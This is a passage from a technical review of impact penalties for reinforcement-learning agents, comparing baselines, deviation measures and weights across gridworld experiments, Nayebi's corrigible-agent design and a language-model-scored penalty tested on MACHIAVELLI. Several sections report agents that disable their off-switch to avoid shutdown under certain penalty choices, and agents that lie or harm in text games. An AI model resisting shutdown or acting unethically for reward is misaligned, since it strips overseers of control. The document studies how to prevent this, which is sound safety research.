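The general formula doesn't require this. V_x(s) can just as well be how much another person could achieve from state s. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build such a method for a setting in which the others act only after the agent has finished, each following a fixed policy. The agent has a probability distribution P over their possible value functions. It receives α₁ times its own task reward throughout and, in the final state s, an extra reward of

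γα₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s)

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count.

This version rewards gains as well as penalizing losses. Replacing V(s) with min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, removes the reward for gains. The result, as in the future-task method, is a value difference that counts only losses. It uses the starting state as its baseline and P(V) as its weights, and is applied once at the end. A third version uses the lowest V(s) among all the possible value functions. It doesn't fit the general form because it takes a single value instead of summing differences.

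They tested the version that rewards gains in a simulated kitchen, where a second agent cooks after the first. For comparison, they ran an agent that applied the same formula to its own ability to do the second agent's task. (This resembles the future-task method without its reference agent.) The table gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the second:

| Values in the extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
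|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| The first agent's own | 1, 0 | 1, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The second agent's | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, both agents with an extra reward close the fridge, so the ingredients don't spoil. The agents differ when the two cooks are not alike. In Peanut, the second cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An agent that imagines doing the cooking itself only wipes the kitchen down. In Salt, a tall first agent may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, turning on the oven early saves the second cook two steps.

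In another experiment, six agents want to play with the same doll but enter by different entrances. The first agent to play decides where to leave it. Under the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst case, it minimizes the distance to the agent furthest away. Under the loss-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. An agent that considers only its own future leaves the doll at its own entrance.

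Caring about others can also create an incentive to interfere. In a third world, one agent loses 20 whenever anyone walks through its garden. The acting agent walks around the garden if its caring coefficient for the owner is 1, but at 10 it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer way too. The loss-only version should remove the reason for the fence if the owner's value at the start already includes the expected trampling.

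The acting agent in these experiments either knew what the others valued or was choosing among a few possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues say in a shorter workshop paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, that they have not tried to work out how to obtain a realistic distribution. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may fail to help or may do harm. Comparing people's rewards is also difficult. If one person's rewards run into the hundreds and another's stay below 1, the first person's dominate the sum unless the designer rescales them, and the right scale is hard to determine.

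The method in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) needs less information because the agent assumes that others would get the rewards it would get in their place. The paper describes this approach as likely to complement impact penalties. It would fail in the peanut kitchen example, though, because the agent has no allergy and would assume the next cook has none either.

### Ranking impact above the task

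All of these methods weigh the penalty against the task, so a valuable enough task can justify any amount of damage. In the mother-child paper, the agent instead pursues its own objective only within a constraint that protects the person affected by its actions.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an attainable utility penalty in a similar way. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority: deferring to a person, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher-priority term.

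The impact term is a penalty for an agent that cannot observe the whole state. It has a belief b, which is a probability distribution over states, and a belief b' after it has acted and a person has responded. With k auxiliary utilities u_i between 0 and 1, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b'[u_i]|

One of the utilities might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent is 90 percent sure that the switch works before an action and 60 percent sure afterward, this utility contributes 0.3/k.

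This is the general form with the all-change rule, but the baseline is unusual. Nayebi's imaginary no-op leaves the world as it is, so the agent compares its new belief with its current one. Turner had rejected this "current state" baseline because it gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Nayebi can use it because deference ranks above the impact penalty. Oddly, the agent can still be penalized for learning something when the world has not changed. For example, if a person's reply convinces the agent that the switch works after all, the expected utility rises from 0.9 to 1 and the agent incurs a penalty.

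Let B be the largest possible size of the task utility, c the size of the smallest impact that counts, and α₄ and α₅ the weights on impact and the task. The condition for impact to outrank the task is

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

With B = 10, c = 0.1 and α₅ = 1, the impact weight has to be above 200. The penalty for an impact of 0.1 then exceeds 20, the width of the task utility's range (−10 to 10).

Like a hard constraint, a strict ranking can forbid making the omelette. If one auxiliary utility depends on whole eggs and breaking them changes the penalty by at least c, the agent would rather ask permission to do nothing than to cook. Avoiding this depends on leaving the eggs out of the auxiliary utilities, but Nayebi's proofs require only that those utilities be diverse and don't specify what they are. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring the penalty as a distance between the model's internal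 representations, but considers it an open problem to extend this from chats of about 4,000 tokens to agents that work for hours.

### Scores from language models

Overman and Bayati drop the requirement that the values measure what anyone can achieve. Their penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is a cautious baseline action, and each q_i is a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model, a rule of thumb or anything else that outputs a number. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. The penalty matches the general form only algebraically, as a distance between positions does, unless the overseers' scores reflect what remains possible after each action.

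Instead of fixing the penalty weight λ in advance, they adjust it after every step:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

The loss ℓ_t measures the harm at step t, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The weight rises when ℓ_t is above α and falls when it is below.

They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions for their usefulness in the game. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. Over ten runs of 100 steps in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the averages were:

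| Agent | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15 percent, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations than it did without a penalty and earned about the same reward. With stricter targets, it earned less reward.

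Overman and Bayati also prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even for an adversarial sequence of states. The guarantee is loose at first. In these games, λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, so if a weight of 0.8 is enough to make the agent always choose the baseline, the bound after 100 steps is still 9 percentage points above the target.

The proof requires only that the baseline action be harmless and that every other action have a penalty above 0. A single overseer that scored the baseline 0 and everything else 1 would satisfy this, although it would penalize a white lie as much as a murder. Good scores should let the agent keep more of its reward at the same rate of violations, but the text games don't test this, because the agent was compared only with one that always took the baseline action and one that had no penalty.

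## Experiments that vary the design choices

To find out which part of a penalty causes a behavior, researchers have to change that part and keep the rest fixed. Three early studies did this on small gridworlds. In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested nearly every combination of baseline, value functions and f. Turner and colleagues varied the design choices in attainable utility preservation one at a time, in a paper released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2020. In their 2020 future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested future-task rewards with and without the reference agent.

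### Crossing baselines with deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues (2019) tested the three standard baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They set the discount factor for the values to either 0.99 or 1 and made f either loss-only or all-change, though f makes no difference for unreachability because 1 − R is never negative. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because it had trouble converging, which left eight penalties for each baseline. Only the penalties with the stepwise baseline include inaction rollouts.

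Each agent learned by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For every penalty in every world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300. They kept the weight with the best average score on the hidden performance function over the last 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They then rescaled the scores so that the desired behavior scores 1 and the undesired behavior scores 0.

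With this tuning, a penalty scores 1 if at least one of the eight weights worked and 0 only if none did, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The table lists the worlds in which each penalty failed. The stepwise column covers only Sushi, belt vase and Box.

| Penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Belt vase, Box | Box |
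| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, loss-only | Sushi | Belt vase, off-switch | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all-change | Sushi | Belt vase | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, loss-only | Sushi | Off-switch | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all-change | Sushi | Belt vase | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted, loss-only | Sushi | Belt vase (sometimes), off-switch | None |
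| Attainable utility, discounted, all-change | Sushi | Belt vase | None |

In Sushi, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and no negative reward for its steps. An agent without an impact penalty scored 0.8, since the two routes are equally long and it had no reason to prefer either. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. No penalty weight could fix the starting-state agents' behavior, because when the routes are otherwise tied, even a tiny starting-state penalty makes the agent take the dish.

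In the belt vase environment, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized using discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0 because they put the vase back on the belt. Agents did well under every penalty with the starting-state and stepwise baselines.

In Box, the agent without a penalty and the agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. Nothing in this world moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same state, which leaves two distinct baselines to compare instead of three.

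Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for the off-switch world because their recursive rollout code assumes a deterministic environment, and this one is not deterministic. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under all eight penalties. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under the three loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the other five penalties. The paper's table of these results is mislabeled "Vase environment summary", the same caption as the belt vase table, so the same penalty can appear to pass in one "Vase" table and fail in the other.

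None of the 16 penalties that ran in all four worlds passed all four, but 13 failed only one. Six of the eight stepwise penalties passed every world they ran in, but none of them ran in the off-switch world.

### Changing one choice at a time

Turner and colleagues ran a stepwise agent in the off-switch world. Their full version of attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise baseline, the all-change rule and rollouts up to time step 9. They compared it with relative reachability, an ordinary Q-learner and variants that each changed one of these choices.

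Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a reward between 0 and 1. The penalty weight λ was 0.67 and the discount factor was 0.996. A model-free agent first learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring purely at random for the first 4,000. The other attainable utility agents reused those Q-values and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. An agent passed a test only if it achieved the best possible outcome.

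| Agent | What changed | Box | Pacing human | Off-switch | Belt vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state variant | Baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction variant | Baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Loss-only variant | f | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free variant | No rollouts, learns instead of planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
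| Relative reachability | Several choices | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learner | No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows that an agent without any penalty passes the belt vase and pallet worlds, so these two test only whether a penalty creates a problem. In the other three, the agent needs a penalty to behave well.

The model-free variant changes two things, so the table alone cannot show which one made it fail. The post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, which describes these experiments, attributes the failure to the one-step comparison. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting five steps, it does not disable the switch, and it still does well in the other worlds.

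Turner and colleagues also varied λ, the discount factor and the number of auxiliary goals for the model-free agent. They expected that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough. That result does not apply to the off-switch test, which this agent fails even with 30 goals.

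The result may also depend on the size of the worlds. The post says the off-switch level has only about 19 states. Box has considerably more, and performance dropped most there when the agent had fewer goals. This would be expected if random goals work by covering a good share of the states, and the post says that serious environments might need exponentially more random goals.

### Adding and removing the reference agent

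The future-task study compared four kinds of agent: one with only its task reward, one with an added reward for being able to return to the starting state ("reversibility"), and future-task agents with and without a baseline. The future-task agents had an exact version and an approximate version that used a small neural network. All of them estimated the auxiliary reward from ten sampled tasks at a time.

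Most agents trained for 50,000 episodes. In Soko-coin the exact agents needed a million and the approximate ones 100,000. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Path vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
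|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Every exact agent converged to the policy that Krakovna and colleagues got by solving for the optimum directly, so their behavior results from the reward rather than from an accident of learning. The exact agent without a baseline took the dish in every episode, even though this lengthened its route in this version of Sushi.

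The approximate agents are less reliable. In Soko-coin, they still caused about a quarter as many side effects as an unpenalized agent when there were two boxes, and about a third as many when there were three. In Sushi, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, with error margins of 0.07 and 0.01, so the difference is not noise. In the other four columns, the results are identical with and without a baseline, including the error margins. Nothing in those worlds changes by itself, so only Sushi tests the baseline's intended function.

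### Which choice causes which behavior

Interference is the easiest effect to attribute, and three studies with different code and different value functions point to the baseline as its source. In the 2019 crossing, all six value-difference penalties interfered in Sushi when they used the starting-state baseline, and none did with the other two baselines. In the study by Turner and colleagues, only the starting-state variant blocked the pallet. Adding a reference agent to the exact future-task reward reduced interference from 1 per episode to 0.

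Unreachability passes Sushi even with the starting-state baseline, but this is only an apparent counterexample, because the penalty is always at its maximum of 1. The belt keeps moving, so the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this as equivalent to a movement penalty and says the agent arguably passes for the wrong reason. The reversibility reward in the future-task study passes in the same way, since it is always 0.

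The unreachability penalty passes in Sushi because of the conveyor belt, and a small change to the world would make it fail. In the two-state example from the section on baselines, an agent that holds on to the dish stays in the starting state, so its penalty is 0. Letting the person eat would bring a penalty of 1 at every step, so the penalty would make the agent interfere.

In this world, the inaction baseline is necessary for offsetting but not sufficient. No penalty produced offsetting with the starting-state or stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties produced it reliably and one produced it some of the time. The other two, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted loss-only relative reachability, never did, because they don't penalize the rescue and so leave the agent nothing to offset. Relative reachability does produce offsetting if the designer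 adds a discount or the all-change rule.

The agent that offset only some of the time was trained with the discounted attainable utility penalty and the loss-only rule. Krakovna and colleagues found this surprising and suspect that the learning had not converged. They are probably right, because the agent with the corresponding version of relative reachability put the vase back and scored 0. Turner and colleagues had a similar problem in the first version of their paper, where an agent interfered in Sushi at one setting of its impact budget. A footnote in *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post announcing that paper, attributed this to the learning process, since planning agents with the same Q-values and budget behaved well. An update to the post confirmed the explanation, and a corrected paper replaced the original. Because a Q-learner can behave better or worse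 than its penalty rewards, there is good reason to trust the planning agents and the exact future-task agents more.

The failure in Box comes from the choice of goals. Unreachability fails there with every baseline and either discount factor, and the reversibility reward fails in both Box and Soko-coin. No baseline can prevent this failure, because the penalty is at its maximum whichever way the agent pushes the box.

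Both of the first two studies suggest that whether the agent disables the off-switch depends on f. Krakovna and colleagues compare three pairs of penalties that use the inaction baseline and differ only in f. In each pair, the agent disables the switch under the loss-only penalty but not under the all-change penalty. Turner and colleagues found the same with the stepwise baseline. With that baseline, the all-change penalty prevents disabling only if the rollout extends past the moment of shutdown, as the model-free agent's failure shows. The inaction baseline needs no such rollout, because the agent in that baseline has been switched off by then.

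Unreachability passes the off-switch test with the inaction baseline, although it counts only losses. Its single goal is to return to the baseline, which here means being switched off, and an agent that has disabled the switch can never do that. Relative reachability includes the same goal but averages it with all the others, so the loss almost disappears. Having only one goal helps unreachability in this test but makes it fail in Box.

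In the 2019 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility passed and failed the same worlds when they used the same baseline, discount and f, except for one result that Krakovna and colleagues attribute to poor convergence. Whether the goals were all states or a set of reward functions made no visible difference. The published methods behave differently because they use different baselines and different choices of f.

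### The disagreement over the off-switch

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* mentions one exception to the agreement between the first two studies but does not explain it. The exception is the off-switch with a starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with any starting-state penalty leave the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues found that the starting-state agent disables it.

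Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents leave the switch alone "probably because this is an irreversible action". Irreversibility can't be the whole explanation, because being shut down is also irreversible and leaves the agent with even fewer options than disabling the switch does.

A likelier cause is the way each group set the penalty weight. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the goal is worth 1. Once the agent has disabled the switch, it spends five steps on the way to the goal, with a penalty of 0.25 at each because it can no longer restore the starting state. Reaching the goal ends the episode and so does shutdown. Either way the agent finishes in a state from which it can reach nothing else, with a final penalty of, say, 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

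- Disabling the switch: 1 − 1.25β − 0.9β
- Accepting shutdown: −0.9β

The final penalties cancel, so the agent disables the switch if β is below 0.8 and accepts shutdown if β is above 0.8. Of the eight weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried, 0.1 and 0.3 would lead to a disabled switch and the other six would not. Their tuning would select one of those six, because it picks the weight with the best hidden score, and in this world an agent that never finishes its task scores best. Turner and colleagues kept λ at 0.67 in every world. They also report that their starting-state agent leaves the switch alone when λ is above 1, where reaching the goal is no longer worthwhile.

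The same reasoning fits the rest of the off-switch results. With the inaction baseline and the loss-only rule, an agent that stays on has lost almost nothing compared with one that is off, so the penalty is close to zero and raising its weight changes little. Under the all-change rule, the agent incurs a penalty at every step for being on when it would have been off, and a high enough weight makes it accept shutdown.

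The studies also differ in their use of rollouts. The starting-state agent of Turner and colleagues looks ahead to time step 9. By then, doing nothing has led to shutdown and every auxiliary value is 0, whereas disabling the switch keeps those values close to their starting levels. This gives the agent an extra reason to disable the switch. The starting-state agents of Krakovna and colleagues had that reason only at the step when shutdown happened. If this were the only factor, the agent would disable the switch at any λ, which isn't what Turner and colleagues found, so the weight must matter too.

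Krakovna and colleagues do not list the weights that their tuning selected, so the published results cannot show whether this explanation is right. Running the starting-state agents over the same range of weights in both implementations would test it. If the explanation is right, the two groups observed the same agent at different weights. The pass in the 2019 crossing would then mean little, because a designer who needs one weight for many situations could not use one that works by making the task not worth finishing.

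### Would relative reachability have passed?

In Turner and colleagues' study, relative reachability failed two tests that the full attainable utility agent passed. It used a different baseline (inaction), f (loss-only), set of goals (one for each state, with clipped values) and weight (λ = 0.2, chosen to match earlier results). Comparing the two agents' results in the table therefore cannot show which difference caused the failures.

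The loss-only variant of attainable utility fails only the off-switch test, and the inaction variant fails only the belt vase test. Relative reachability fails exactly these two tests. Turner and colleagues conclude that their method does better in these tests because of better design choices, and they expect that relative reachability would pass all five with the stepwise baseline and the all-change rule.

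They did not run that agent, but the prediction is probably correct, because the 2019 crossing tested most of the relevant cases. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and the all-change rule passed Sushi, belt vase and Box there. With the inaction baseline and the all-change rule, it passed the off-switch. The agent should also avoid the pacing human, since relative reachability already did so in the form that Turner and colleagues tested. The remaining untested case is the off-switch with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, which the code of Krakovna and colleagues could not handle.

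### Weights, models and missing worlds

The penalty weight is the hardest part of these results to apply in practice. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tuned it using the hidden performance function, which a real designer does not have. A designer who could write down that function could use it as the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. In the future-task study, Krakovna and colleagues similarly chose the highest of eight weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, at which an exact agent still earned its full task reward. For the approximate agents, they accepted 90 percent of that reward.

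Neither of these rules needs a hidden score, but both assume that the agent should finish its task. In the off-switch world, they would choose a weight that lets the agent disable the switch, because it can't finish otherwise. A designer would have to set the weight in a different world and hope that it also works in this one. Turner and colleagues found that a single λ of 0.67 worked in all five of their worlds, which is modest evidence that a weight can transfer. Overman and Bayati still list the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the main limitations of attainable utility preservation.

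Krakovna and colleagues also helped their agents in 2019 by giving them a perfect model of what follows a no-op, and the planning agents of Turner and colleagues had a perfect model of the whole environment. In the future-task study, agents instead estimated the outcome of a no-op from their own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model, though that assumption is usually accurate in environments where little moves.

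The choice of worlds matters even more, because researchers designed most of them to bring out a failure they had already thought of, usually in a single layout. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that there may be bad incentives they have not considered, and they regard good behavior in these tests as a bare minimum.

The experiments also leave out some failures that the papers considered. The 2019 paper recommends the stepwise baseline, but none of its worlds contains a door that the agent should close behind it. The future-task paper recommends the inaction baseline because of that door problem, but it doesn't test a world where the agent could put a vase back on a belt, although an appendix discusses the problem. Each paper's preferred baseline therefore shows no failures partly because the tests leave out the world in which it fails. An experiment with both worlds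 would have shown each baseline failing in one of them, at least with a discounted penalty.

### Later experiments

Later work has mostly extended these methods instead of repeating the comparisons. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. The paper described relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as candidate methods that needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

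In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility alone to SafeLife. A SafeLife level probably has millions of states, so they could not give each state a random reward. Instead, they trained a network to compress what the agent sees into a short list of numbers (16 in the version the post describes) and used one random weighted sum of those numbers as the only auxiliary reward. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead, without using a model or rollouts.

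The post treats this as strong evidence that attainable utility preservation is not really about keeping states reachable. If it were, a larger world would need more auxiliary goals, and this one needed only one. The experiment does count against the worry that the number of goals must grow with the number of states. But its goal was a reward computed from a compressed image, which varies smoothly with what is on the screen and so responds to changes across the whole level. The random rewards in the gridworlds had no such structure. Since the kind of goal changed along with the size of the world, the result does not separate their effects.

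This test did not include relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues note achieves similar results in small worlds but has difficulty scaling. The experiments therefore don't show whether the two methods would still pass and fail together in a large world, as they did in the 2019 crossing.

In *Standing Still Is Not an Option*, Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023) come closest to continuing the baseline experiments. They point out that attainable utility preservation assumes the agent can do nothing for a step, which some environments do not allow. They introduce four baselines that work without a no-op and test all of them on AI safety gridworlds, where they report only small losses in performance. The method can now be used in more environments, but the evidence still comes from the same kind of small world as the original results.
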